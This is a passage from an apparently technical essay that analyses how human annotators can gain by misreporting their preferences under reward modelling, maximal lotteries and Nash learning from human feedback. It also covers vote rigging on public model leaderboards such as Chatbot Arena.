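One of the two annotators who prefer a now reports the ranking a, b, c, x. She still compares x with a honestly and reverses only her comparisons of x with b and c, which lowers x's score by two points. The scores become 12 for a and 11 for x, so her favorite, a, wins.

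The maximal lottery returns x with probability 1 before and after the lie. Three of the five annotators rank x first, so it beats every rival by at least 3 to 2 whatever the other two report. The lie only reduces x's majorities over b and c from 5–0 to 4–1. Under Borda, by contrast, the comparisons with b and c affect the choice between x and a, although nobody wants b or c to win.

This lie is a failure of even the weakest test of strategyproofness, which counts a lie as a gain only if one response is certain to be chosen when the annotator is honest and another, which she prefers, is certain to be chosen when she lies. The test assumes nothing about her preferences over lotteries, and a rule that fails it also fails under ST, SD, PC and expected utility. Aziz and colleagues, citing a theorem of Alan Taylor, note that the Borda rule, Copeland's rule and several other familiar rules fail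 it. Maximal lotteries pass, since no lie can replace one Condorcet winner with another that the liar prefers.

The other annotators may respond in kind. Suppose each annotator who lies moves the main rival of her favorite to the bottom and leaves the rest of her ranking unchanged:

| Annotators who bury a rival | x | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| One supporter of a | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
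| One supporter of a, one of x | 11 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Both supporters of a, one of x | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| All five | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

Under the reward model, the lead switches between x and a as more annotators lie. When all five lie, b wins, even though every annotator actually prefers both x and a to b. The maximal lottery returns x in every row.

An extension of an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows which annotators might want to lie in practice. They imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families. The majority would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly and harms the minority a great deal.

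Suppose eight high-income students and two low-income students rank six responses. The high-income students rank general advice first and Pell Grant advice second. The low-income students reverse this order, and everyone ranks the four weaker responses below both. General advice wins by 48 points to 42. If the low-income students rank general advice last instead, its score drops to 40 and the Pell Grant advice wins.

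Here the students' lie corrects a result that leaves a strong need unmet. A maximal lottery would return the general advice whether or not they lied, so lying wouldn't help them. But under Borda, two students with only a slight preference for any other second-placed response could change the result in the same way.

### Why more responses make burying stronger

Suppose every annotator ranks x and a in the top two places. The two responses then have equal scores against everything else, and x leads a by exactly its majority margin over a, which we can call M. An annotator who prefers a can move x from second place to last. With m responses, this costs x m − 2 points. If k annotators do it, a overtakes x when

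k · (m − 2) > M.

With three responses, one liar removes a single point, which in a group of five split 3 to 2 would only produce a tie. With four she removes two, enough to change the winner. For 1,000 annotators of whom 550 prefer x and 450 prefer a, the margin is 100, and the number of liars needed falls quickly:

| Responses | Liars needed for a to win |
|---|---|
| 4 | 51 |
| 12 | 11 |
| 52 | 3 |
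| 103 | 1 |

The number of false *comparisons* that a needs is 101 in each case, apart from rounding up to whole annotators. Additional responses only give each liar more comparisons to falsify. Under the maximal lottery, all 450 supporters of a could lie without any effect, because the other 550 rank x first.

The table assumes each annotator judges every pair. Most preference data is much sparser, and an annotator who compares x with only three other responses can remove at most three of its wins. Her influence depends on how many of her comparisons pair x with a response she likes less.

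Language models can easily produce many responses, but Halpern and colleagues point out that these tend to cluster around a few answers, with differences only in wording or length. Ten paraphrases of a poor answer give a lying annotator ten chances to rank x below it. Halpern and colleagues also describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors when fitting the rewards. If the developer measures similarity well, the ten paraphrases together would count for about as much as one response, which should limit the effect of the lie.

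Adding a near-duplicate option can change the Borda winner even when everyone is honest. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example with colors. Three of five people prefer blue to red, so blue wins when these are the only options. Green is then added, and everyone ranks it directly below red. The rankings are now red, green, blue for two people and blue, red, green for three. Red wins with 7 points to 6 for blue and 2 for green.

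In this example, the majority has a reason to lie. If two of the three annotators who like blue best report the ranking blue, green, red, the scores become 6 for blue, 5 for red and 4 for green. Under a maximal lottery, they would get blue by being honest.

### When the reward model removes the incentive

An annotator can also have a reason to lie under the maximal lottery but not under Borda. In the opening cycle, the third and fourth annotators both rank the responses b, c, a. Either one alone gains under the maximal lottery by ranking b last. Under Borda, their favorite b already wins with 6 points, so neither has a reason to lie.

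The fifth annotator now has the incentive to misreport. She ranks the responses c, a, b, and if she reports honestly she gets b, her last choice. If she reports a, c, b instead, a and b tie with 6 points each. If the developer breaks the tie at random, she has an even chance of getting a instead of b, which is better for her under SD. Under the maximal lottery, the same misreport would select a with certainty. By PC, that is only as good for her as the lottery from her honest report, which returns something better than a with probability 1/5 and something worse with probability 1/5.

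Misreporting under Borda is riskier for the two annotators who rank a first. If one of them reports a, c, b, all three responses tie with 5 points. If both do, c wins with 6 points, although they like it least. Burying one rival under Borda moves its points to others, so annotators who don't coordinate can make another rival win.

Neither rule is therefore safer for every set of annotators, and only simulations can show which of them rewards lies more often.

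### Policies that stay close to a reference model

So far, the response with the highest reward has won outright. In practice, developers train the language model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before this training. Halpern and colleagues give the solution for an ideal optimizer. The probability of each response is proportional to

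(its probability under the reference model) · e^(β · r),

where β sets how strongly training favors high rewards. Responses with lower rewards keep some probability, so a lie that changes the order of two close rivals no longer has to change everything.

We can work this out for the example in which x leads by 13 to 12. All five annotators prefer x and a to b and c, so the rewards need a penalty to stay finite. Suppose the penalty makes the number of rivals a response beats, averaged over annotators, equal to the predicted number plus 0.1 times its reward. The honest rewards are then about 1.56 for x, 1.28 for a, −0.62 for b and −2.21 for c. After one annotator buries x, they are about 1.07 for a, 0.83 for x, −0.30 for b and −1.60 for c. If the reference model gives all four responses the same probability, training produces these policies:

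| β | Her report | a | x | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest | 40% | 53% | 6% | 1% |
| 1 | x last | 47% | 37% | 12% | 3% |
| 10 | honest | 6% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | x last | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

With β at 10, the lie works almost as well as if the top-scoring response were always chosen. With β at 1, it raises the probability of her favorite by only 7 percentage points. It also raises the probability of getting b or c, both poor responses, from 7% to 15%, because the points she took from x went to them.

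Her lie is then no longer an improvement under SD. She still gains slightly under PC, because a draw from the new policy is better for her than a draw from the old one with probability 31% and worse with probability 29%. If her utility is 1 for a, u for x and 0 for the others, she gains only if u is below about 0.48. At β = 10 she gains for any u below 1.

A different reference model would change these probabilities, but the lie would still multiply the odds of a against x by about 1.7 when β is 1 and by more than 170 when β is 10.

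Developers can't reduce the effect of the lie without also reducing the effect of honest reports. At β = 1, x gets only 53% even though a majority ranks it first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* objects that such a policy is a compromise between the annotators' choice and an unaligned pretrained model. Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on how good the reference model is, which the annotators' comparisons don't measure.

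*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about reward modelling in a different setting. In its model, labelers can misreport which option they prefer but not how strongly, and their choices contain almost no randomness. In the limit, the training method becomes a strategyproof rule that decides issue by issue. The outcome is close to a weighted average of what each labeler wants. In the Borda examples, by contrast, small score differences decide which response comes first, and a high β turns them into large differences in probability.

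### How hard it is to find a good lie

Under Borda, a single liar can easily work out which lie to tell, so the difficulty of finding one is no defense against her. She puts the response she wants to win at the top and ranks the others from fewest to most points received from the other annotators. In the example with four responses, the other four annotators give x 11 points, b 4 and c 0, so she reports a, c, b, x. If this ranking doesn't make response a win, no ranking does. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), showed that a fast method of this kind exists.

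Finding a successful lie is much harder in theory for blocs. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011) proves that the problem is NP-hard for just two liars, so no known method is fast in every case as the number of responses grows. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger also published a hardness proof that year. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang had shown in 2007 that the problem is NP-hard when some votes count more than others.

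The difficulty arises because each member's ranking must assign every number of points from 0 to m − 1 exactly once. The bloc therefore has to give points to its favorite's rivals, and it must spread these fixed amounts so that no rival gets too many, much like packing items into boxes with limited space.

NP-hardness offers little protection against lying annotators, because it concerns the worst case for long lists of responses. Two liars ranking four responses have only 24 · 24 = 576 pairs of rankings to try. For longer lists, quick approximate methods borrowed from packing and scheduling problems usually work. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) describes experiments with two such methods, which indicate that the Borda rule has very little defense against blocs in practice.

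The argument from hardness is weaker still for preference data, because annotators often report each pair separately and their answers need not form a ranking. A bloc can then split its votes between the two responses in each pair as it likes. Finding out whether its favorite can win is the same problem as finding out whether a sports team can still finish first, given the games left to play. Standard network-flow algorithms solve this quickly, even for large blocs and many responses.

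Annotators who misreport often don't need an algorithm. When only one rival keeps their favorite response from winning, each can mark that rival as worse in every pair where it appears and answer everything else honestly.

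## How often lying pays in simulations, laboratory votes and public leaderboards

An annotator can gain by lying under a maximal lottery or a reward model, but single examples don't show how often the chance arises. Brandl and colleagues estimated this for maximal lotteries in their 2018 paper by generating random groups of annotators and checking whether anyone in each group could gain by lying.

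### Random annotators under maximal lotteries

A profile is a set of rankings, one per annotator. Brandl and colleagues drew profiles from the impartial anonymous culture model, which describes a profile only by the number of annotators with each ranking and makes every possible set of these counts equally likely. They drew 2,000 profiles for each combination of three to six responses and an odd number of annotators up to 29. For each profile, they tried every false ranking that any annotator could report and checked whether the new lottery was better for her under stochastic dominance (SD).

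Under the margin-size version, the share of profiles in which someone can gain quickly approaches the probability that there is no Condorcet winner. This fits the theorems, since nobody can gain when there is a Condorcet winner, and somebody always can when there is none and every ranking occurs. With three responses, this probability approaches 1/16 as the group grows. Under the direction-only version, tested with five responses, the share is much lower and falls as the group grows, because fewer majorities then have a margin of 1.

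We can check the smallest cases by hand. With three responses, three annotators can produce 56 profiles. Two are cycles, and nobody can gain in either. Five annotators can produce 252 profiles, of which 12 are cycles. Each of the 12 is either the opening example or Aziz and colleagues' example with the responses renamed, so someone can gain in all of them. They make up 4.8% of the profiles, already close to the limit of 6.25%.

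The chance of a Condorcet winner falls as the number of responses grows. Brandl and colleagues drew a separate sample of 100,000 profiles for each of these combinations and found a Condorcet winner in the following shares:

| Responses | 5 annotators | 51 annotators | 501 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.3% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| 11 | 57.7% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 21 | 41.7% | 31.8% | 30.9% |

With 21 responses and 501 annotators, a single annotator could gain under stochastic dominance (SD) in at most 69% of profiles. The true share may be lower, because 501 annotators can't cover every possible ranking of 21 responses and the tests of lying cover at most six responses. Even with 21 responses, the margin-size lottery gives positive probability to only 2.87 of them on average.

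Brandl and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds because random rankings produce a Condorcet winner less often than real rankings do. They cite a summary of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that majority cycles do occur but are probably not widespread. It is less clear whether the same holds for preference data, because annotators who compare near-identical responses may choose almost at random. Their rankings could then resemble the simulated rankings more than they resemble voters' rankings.

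The simulations also leave out some lies, because an annotator who maximizes expected utility can gain from changes that SD doesn't rank, even when there is a Condorcet winner. They count all gains equally, although a lie has less effect as the margins grow.

### The same count for Borda

Brandl and colleagues didn't test the Borda rule, but with five annotators and three responses we can do so by hand. Suppose the developer breaks ties at random. An annotator who ranks the responses x, y, z can then gain under SD in two situations:

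- If y ties with x for first place or leads x by one point, and z is at least two points behind x, she can bury y.
- If z ties with y for first place, or wins with a lead of one point over y, she can report y as her favorite.

At least one annotator is in one of these situations in 78 of the 252 profiles:

| Rule | Profiles in which someone can gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 78 | 31% |
| Maximal lottery, margin size | 12 | 4.8% |
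| Maximal lottery, direction only | 0 | 0% |

In a large group, counting opportunities to gain by lying would instead make Borda look safer. With three responses, a single liar under Borda needs the top two scores to be within one point of each other, which becomes rare as the number of annotators grows. Under the margin-size lottery, the share of profiles in which someone can gain rises toward 1/16. However, a successful lie under Borda can make or break a tie for first place, while one under the margin-size lottery usually shifts the probabilities only slightly.

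### Blocs in simulated elections

Since one voter rarely matters in a large election, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested blocs. They built 126,637 elections with three candidates from German opinion polls held between 1977 and 2008, in which respondents rated politicians. For each of 54 voting rules, they counted the elections in which the voters who prefer some other candidate to the honest winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots. These are the results for four of the rules:

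| Rule | Elections a bloc can manipulate |
|---|---|
| Borda | 37.7% |
| Black's rule: the Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Borda winner | 23.1% |
| Minimax, another name for the maximin rule | 15.4% |
| Hare, or instant runoff: repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places | 2.0% |

Borda has only a small advantage here to offset its weakness. When everyone votes honestly, it elects the candidate with the highest total rating in 95.4% of these elections, compared with 95.2% for minimax.

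The results were very similar when Green-Armytage and colleagues used American survey data, a model with voters and candidates spread over eight political dimensions, or the impartial anonymous culture of the maximal lottery simulations. But when each of 99 voters picked a ranking independently and at random, blocs could manipulate many of the rules in nearly every election. Such estimates therefore depend heavily on how evenly the model splits the voters.

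The improvement from Borda to Black's rule is an instance of a theorem. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie, in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* (2016), consider what happens when a rule first checks for a Condorcet winner and applies its usual method only if there is none. They prove that this never lets a bloc manipulate a profile that was safe before, as long as a majority that knows the other ballots can elect any candidate it agrees on. Green-Armytage and colleagues found the same result independently. The proof is short:

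1. Suppose no bloc can manipulate the original rule when everyone else is honest, and the rule selects c. Then no majority prefers another candidate to c, because that majority could have elected its candidate.
2. No other candidate is therefore the Condorcet winner, and c still wins after the developer adds the test.
3. Suppose a bloc now lies to elect d. Only voters who prefer d to c change their ballots, so d still has no majority over c and can't pass the test.
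4. The original rule must therefore have selected d from the false ballots. But then the bloc could have manipulated the original rule, which contradicts the first step.

For Borda and most other common rules, the test also makes some profiles safe that weren't before. A developer could apply the same idea to a reward model by selecting the Condorcet winner if the comparisons yield one and the response with the highest reward otherwise.

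The test doesn't make a rule immune to lying. Suppose three annotators report the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and a deterministic rule breaks this cycle by selecting a. If the first annotator's true ranking is a, c, b, then c is the honest Condorcet winner, and her lie gets her a instead. Another annotator could gain in the same way if the rule selected b or c. A maximal lottery gives each response probability 1/3 here, which is no better for the first annotator than c under PC.

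Durand and colleagues also identify Condorcet winners that no bloc can displace under any deterministic rule that selects Condorcet winners. Such a winner must have, for any two rivals, a majority of voters who prefer it to both. With three responses, this means a majority ranks the winner first, so a bloc can't move a maximal lottery either. Neither these theorems nor the 54 simulated rules cover maximal lotteries in general, so there is no comparable figure for how often blocs can manipulate them.

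### What a liar has to know

All these counts assume that liars know how everyone else votes. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, studied what people do when they know less. They recruited 144 participants in Bonn to vote under the Borda rule in groups of three. Each group chose among four options, with these preferences:

| Player | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
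|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | b | c | d |
| B | b | a | c | d |
| C | c | b | a | d |

If everyone is honest, option b beats option a by one point. Player A can make option a win by ranking b last, which earns her 14 units of money instead of 9, a difference of 1.50 euros. She would receive 3 units if c won and nothing if d won.

Players B and C knew only their own preferences, while A knew everyone's. When A had to vote without seeing the other votes, only 11% to 17% of A players told a lie that would have won against honest opponents. When A saw the other votes first, 50% to 52% of those who could gain by lying lied.

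Many of the others lied in the opposite direction. When they couldn't see the votes, 47% of the players in A's role ranked b first, although they preferred a. If A buries b, a leads by only one point, so a mistake by another player could let c win. Ranking b first gives b, A's second choice, a fairly safe lead of three points.

Kube and Puppe consider the 50% an upper bound for elections in general, because their setting made lying unusually easy. That seems reasonable for annotators who don't care much about the outcome, but less convincing for an organized group with much more than 1.50 euros at stake.

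Under a maximal lottery, player A would have had no reason to lie. Option b is the Condorcet winner, and if A buries it, the lottery becomes uniform over a, b and c. This pays her 8.67 units on average, compared with 9 for certain if she is honest.

An annotator would also need more information to lie well. Burying a second choice in a cycle of three responses helps only if the cycle runs in one of its two directions, and the annotator's own ranking makes the other direction more likely. Across the 12 cycles with five annotators each, burying the second choice helps only 6 of the 60 annotators. It hurts the other 54, and for most of them it makes their last choice certain to be selected. Some of the 54 could gain from a different lie, but they would have to know the margins to find it.

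Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to cast profitable votes under eight voting methods, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one of six types of partial information about the other votes. The networks learned to manipulate Borda well despite this limit, but they mostly failed under instant runoff, where a manipulator with full information could profit considerably. Minimax and Split Cycle resisted manipulation best overall. Both select the Condorcet winner when there is one, as maximal lotteries do.

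These four studies all find opportunities to lie or people who take them, but their numbers measure different things:

| Study | Who lies | What the liar knows | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandl and colleagues | one annotator | all reports | profiles in which a lie pays under SD |
| Green-Armytage and colleagues | a bloc of any size | all votes | elections a bloc can change in its favor |
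| Kube and Puppe | one person | all preferences, sometimes also the votes | people who use an opportunity to lie |
| Holliday and colleagues | one neural network | partial information | whether lying is profitable on average |

The 50% in the laboratory is a share of people who already had an opportunity to gain by lying, while the 37.7% for Borda in the German data is the share of elections in which such an opportunity exists. Neither figure measures how often annotators would lie about preference data.

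### Rigging a public leaderboard

Public leaderboards for language models collect pairwise votes from anyone who visits, so outsiders can try to influence the rankings. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The platform then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, as developers do for a reward model.

Keeping models anonymous gives leaderboards limited protection against manipulation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) finds that an attacker can recognize a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. Starting from about 1.7 million real votes, the paper simulates an attacker who votes only when that model appears. Six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the fifth model to first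 place took 3,127 votes, and moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took 381. The attacker has to enter many more prompts than votes because the chosen model rarely appears, and the move from fifth to first took about 206,000 prompts.

An attacker can avoid most of this waiting by also voting on other models' matches. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that all the scores depend on one another, so a vote on any match can affect any model's rank. In the simplest case, the attacker votes against a rival just ahead of the target, which lowers the rival's score much as burying does under Borda.

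A vote can help the target model even if neither the target nor its rival is in the match. Suppose the target has played only against model c, the rival has played only against model d, and each has won half of its matches. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives the target the same score as c and the rival the same score as d. If d has beaten c by 51 votes to 49, the rival ranks above the target. Three more votes for c over d put the target ahead.

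This indirect effect occurs only if the two models have faced different opponents. If both have played equally often against every other model, the one with more wins ranks higher, and votes on matches between other models can't change their order.

Min and colleagues simulated two rigging strategies with 20,000 new votes, slightly more than 1% of the existing total. Rigging only the target's matches raised the target by about four places on average, while rigging every match raised it by about ten. Targets rose five or six places even when they didn't appear in any of the new matches. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the target's gain by only about one place.

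A leaderboard's top rank can depend on a few votes even when nobody rigs it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal changes the top model. Among 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough. The second-placed model had lost those two votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

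Such upsets lower a model's score more than ordinary losses do, because a loss counts in proportion to the model's predicted chance of winning. Losing to an opponent it is predicted to beat 95% of the time lowers its score almost twice as much as losing to an equal opponent.

Two votes can be decisive only if the top two models are almost tied, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the ranking. Huang and colleagues found something similar in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changes the top team. MT-bench, which uses carefully designed questions and expert annotators, was much more stable. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. But MT-bench compares only six models, which may also help explain the difference.

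A follow-up paper, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026), compares different kinds of changes to the same 57,477 votes. Reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine was enough to change which model ranked first. The method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set of changes, which may be why it needed five removals where Huang and colleagues needed two.

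Choosing the right votes is essential, because the overall ranking barely moved when Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random. Under a stricter standard, where one model overtakes another only if their confidence intervals no longer overlap, overtaking took about 13 times as many changes on average, so a leaderboard that reports close models as tied is considerably harder to rig. Their method needed about 74 actions on average to move a chosen model past a particular rank, compared with 92 for Min and colleagues' method.

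Platforms can also make rigging harder by requiring users to log in, limiting how often they vote and looking for unusual voting patterns. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes work with Chatbot Arena on such measures. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to rig its rankings. Developers who collect preference data can prevent rigging more easily because they usually know who their annotators are and decide which pairs each one sees.

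All four leaderboard papers study Bradley–Terry scores. A maximal lottery over the models would remove some of the weaknesses they describe. An upset against a weak opponent wouldn't hurt the top model as long as it still won most of its matches with that opponent. But the majority between the top two models would depend only on matches between those two, and Hays and colleagues report that a pair on Arena may have only tens of votes. If x beats y by 26 votes to 24 and both beat every other model, the maximal lottery selects x with certainty. Three more votes for y would make the lottery select y with certainty.

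## Annotators in Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward a maximal lottery without fitting a reward model. Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), partly because a reward model gives each response a single score and so can't represent a majority cycle.

In the first of the method's two stages, developers fit a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. Munos and colleagues start with a language model prompted to act as an expert rater of summaries, then train it on 92,820 human comparisons. The resulting model's predictions matched about 78% of human ratings in a test set, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

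In the second stage, the language model in training writes one response and an opponent writes another. The preference model's prediction is the reward. The opponent is a mixture of the current model and the reference model, because a model that trains only against itself can cycle among policies without converging. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average.

### From preference rates to a maximal lottery

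If n annotators all judge a pair, the share who prefer x to y is 1/2 plus the majority margin divided by 2n. Adding a constant to every payoff in a game, or dividing every payoff by the same positive number, doesn't change the best strategies. The equilibrium of the game with these shares as payoffs is therefore the maximal lottery, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves. The proof also covers annotators who are indifferent between two responses, as long as they choose between them at random.

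The paper tests this on a small language model with 2,048 simulated comparisons of three colors. When the preferences formed a cycle, the trained model named each color about a third of the time, while a model trained on rewards always named the same one. The experiment used the share of votes for each pair directly and did not penalize the model for diverging from the reference model, so it shows that training can reach a maximal lottery under simple conditions.

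Neither paper analyzes annotators' incentives. Munos and colleagues treat each label as the true preference of a randomly drawn person. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* lists participation among the advantages of maximal lotteries and defines strategic voting in an appendix, but doesn't apply either idea to annotators.

Munos and colleagues show that the equilibrium can be less sensitive to the mix of annotators than a reward model is. Their example has three equally common types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If one type's share falls by one percentage point, one response loses one point of probability and the other two gain half a point each. A policy that maximizes reward would put all its probability on a single response. But the equilibrium changes smoothly only because of the cycle. With only two responses, it also jumps from one to the other when the majority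 changes.

### A limit on what a group can gain

Work on strategic annotators has focused on reward models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for example, discusses payments that encourage honest answers and ways to combine several reward models, but not Nash learning. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare manipulation under RLHF and Nash learning.

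They group annotators by favorite response and ask how much a group can raise the probability of its favorite by lying together. They want a limit on that probability that rises linearly with the group's share of annotators and reaches 100% only when the group includes everyone. Maximal lotteries have no such limit. Suppose 34.3% of annotators like *a* best, 32.3% like *b* best and 33.3% like *c* best, and each group is evenly split between the other two responses. Then *a* beats *b* by 51% to 49% and *c* by 50.5% to 49.5%, so the maximal lottery selects *a*. Response *c* also beats *b* by 50.5% to 49.5%.

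Now all supporters of c bury a, the one response that beats c, by reporting that they prefer b to a. Response b then beats a by about 66% to 34%, which creates a cycle with one large margin and two tiny ones. The lottery gives c a probability of 94%, although only a third of the annotators like it best.

Kim and colleagues propose a different rule, which makes each response's probability proportional to its lowest share of votes against any rival. In the example, the same lie raises c's probability from 33.2% to only 37.1%.

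To prove their limit, let w be the group's share of the annotators and u the lowest share of votes for its favorite when everyone is honest.

1. The group can't increase u by lying, since its members already choose their favorite in every pair.
2. Each other group also chooses its own favorite in every pair, so the lowest shares of the other responses add up to at least 1 − w.
3. The group's favorite therefore gets a probability of at most u/(u + 1 − w), which is never more than (1 + w)/2.

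For the supporters of c, the limit is about 43%. They can still gain from lying, so the rule isn't strategyproof. It also doesn't always select the Condorcet winner. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two responses, the rule returns that response with a probability of only 51%. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always select the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group's favorite a minimum fraction of the group's share.

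They also simulated lies using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, a group's lie raised the probability of its favorite by 6.1 percentage points under reward modelling and 1.2 points under Nash learning. A version of their own rule that leans slightly toward majority winners reduced the average gain to less than 0.1 points. The result favors Nash learning over reward modelling, but it comes from one set of rankings, and a few groups could have gained much more than the average.

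### Separate labels and cycles

The guarantees for maximal lotteries require more orderly data than developers usually have. The table below shows how well three of them hold as the assumptions change. The table is an inference from the proofs, not a published result.

| Guarantee | Separate labels, raw counts | Average for each pair | Reference-model penalty | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
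| A single liar can't gain under PC when there is a Condorcet winner | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Nobody gains under PC by abstaining | holds if she would label every pair | holds only with reweighted preferences | holds only with reweighted preferences | fails |
| No bloc gains under ST | holds | holds | holds, but rules out nothing | fails |

Annotators who label pairs separately can report cycles. This doesn't weaken the protection of Condorcet winners, and the other two proofs don't need rankings either. The participation proof adds up comparisons one pair at a time, and the ST proof uses only the direction in which each lie moves a margin.

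Separate labels are also enough to find a maximal lottery when people are honest. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes an urn of balls that represent the options. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and compares them, so no voter has to submit a ranking. With enough balls, the distribution of winners over many rounds comes close to a maximal lottery.

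### Few labels per person and uneven pairs

Most annotators label only a few pairs, and the preference model estimates each pair's preference rate from whatever labels it has. Munos and colleagues see an advantage in that, with enough data, this rate doesn't depend on how often the pair appears, whereas a reward model's scores do. But averaging removes the protection of Condorcet winners, because annotators no longer count equally toward the margins, and the participation proof needs a correction.

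For a pair that an annotator labels, let v be her label (1 for x over y, −1 for the reverse), A the average of the other labels and N the number of labels including hers. Let d be the share of the other labels that disagree with hers. Let p be the maximal lottery with her labels and q the one without them. Then:

- Her label changes the pair's margin by (v − A)/N, which equals v · 2d/N.
- The sum of p(x) · q(y) times these changes is the margin of p over q with her labels plus the margin of q over p without them. Both are at least zero.

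Taking part therefore can't leave her worse off if we weight her preference on each pair by 2d/N and ignore the pairs she didn't label. These weights are largest where few people labeled the pair and most of them disagreed with her, regardless of how much she cares about the pair.

Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with 60% of the labels. The pair b and c has 10 labels, while the other two pairs have 1,000 each. An annotator who ranks b first, c second and a third now labels all three pairs honestly. Her label for b over c raises b's majority over c to 7 out of 11, while her other two labels change almost nothing. The probability of a, her last choice, rises from 33.3% to 40.6%, and b and c fall to 29.9% and 29.6%. She would have done better to abstain under any utility function that fits her ranking.

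If all three pairs had started with 10 labels each, her participation would have produced probabilities of 3/7 for a, 3/7 for b and 1/7 for c. Under PC, this is as good for her as the uniform lottery. But starting with equal numbers avoids harm only if she labels every pair. If the developer shows her only b and c, her honest answer raises the probability of a to 40.5%. The developer can therefore harm an honest annotator by choosing which pairs she labels, although she can also benefit from skipping the right pair herself.

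Solving the game with raw counts instead of averages would restore participation for annotators who label everything. But a majority could then look large just because the developer collected many labels for that pair, so the lottery would depend on the sampling schedule. Collecting the same number of labels for each pair avoids this, but is practical only for a small, fixed set of responses.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

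Munos and colleagues, like developers who use reward models, penalize a policy for moving away from a reference model. They subtract τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and use τ = 0.008 in their main experiments. They prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. The probability of each response y is proportional to

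(its probability under the reference model) · e^(P(y)/τ),

where P(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from the equilibrium itself. This has the same form as the solution for a reward model, with the win rate in place of the reward.

The penalized equilibrium gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce, so, unlike a maximal lottery, it never selects a Condorcet winner with certainty.

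Suppose 100 annotators judge every pair. Response a beats b by 53 to 47 and c by 51 to 49, and b beats c by 53 to 47. The maximal lottery selects a. With τ = 0.008 and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, the equilibrium gives a only 78.5%. One annotator ranks the responses a, c, b. She can bury c by labeling b as better:

| Her label for b and c | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
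| honest (c is better) | 78.5% | 5.1% | 16.3% |
| false (b is better) | 79.5% | 5.7% | 14.9% |

She gains under PC because a draw from the new policy is better for her than a draw from the old one with probability 17.8% and worse with probability 17.1%. If she values a at 1, c at u and b at 0, she gains when u is below about 0.62. Under the maximal lottery, she would have had her favorite for certain and no reason to lie. The penalty thus removes the protection of Condorcet winners even when everyone labels every pair. It also gives every label some effect, though a small one in a large group. A new label for y over z raises y's win rate and lowers z's, so the old probabilities no longer satisfy the formula.

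In a close cycle, however, the penalty can make honesty the better choice. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by the same margin m as a share of the annotators, and the reference model is uniform. The equilibrium is then uniform for any τ. If b gains a little support against c, the formula gives changes in these proportions, where s = m/(6τ):

- a changes by 2s
- b changes by 1 − s
- c changes by −(1 + s)

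When the penalty is strong, s is close to zero and the label moves probability from c to b. When it is weak, s is large and most of the benefit goes to a, as under a maximal lottery. An annotator who ranks the responses b, c, a gains from a small lie about b and c under PC if m is above 2τ, and under SD if m is above 6τ. With τ = 0.008, these thresholds are majorities of only 50.8% and 52.4%. The penalty that Munos and colleagues used would therefore remove the incentive to lie only when annotators are almost evenly split. A stronger penalty would remove it at larger majorities too, but would also reduce the effect of honest labels.

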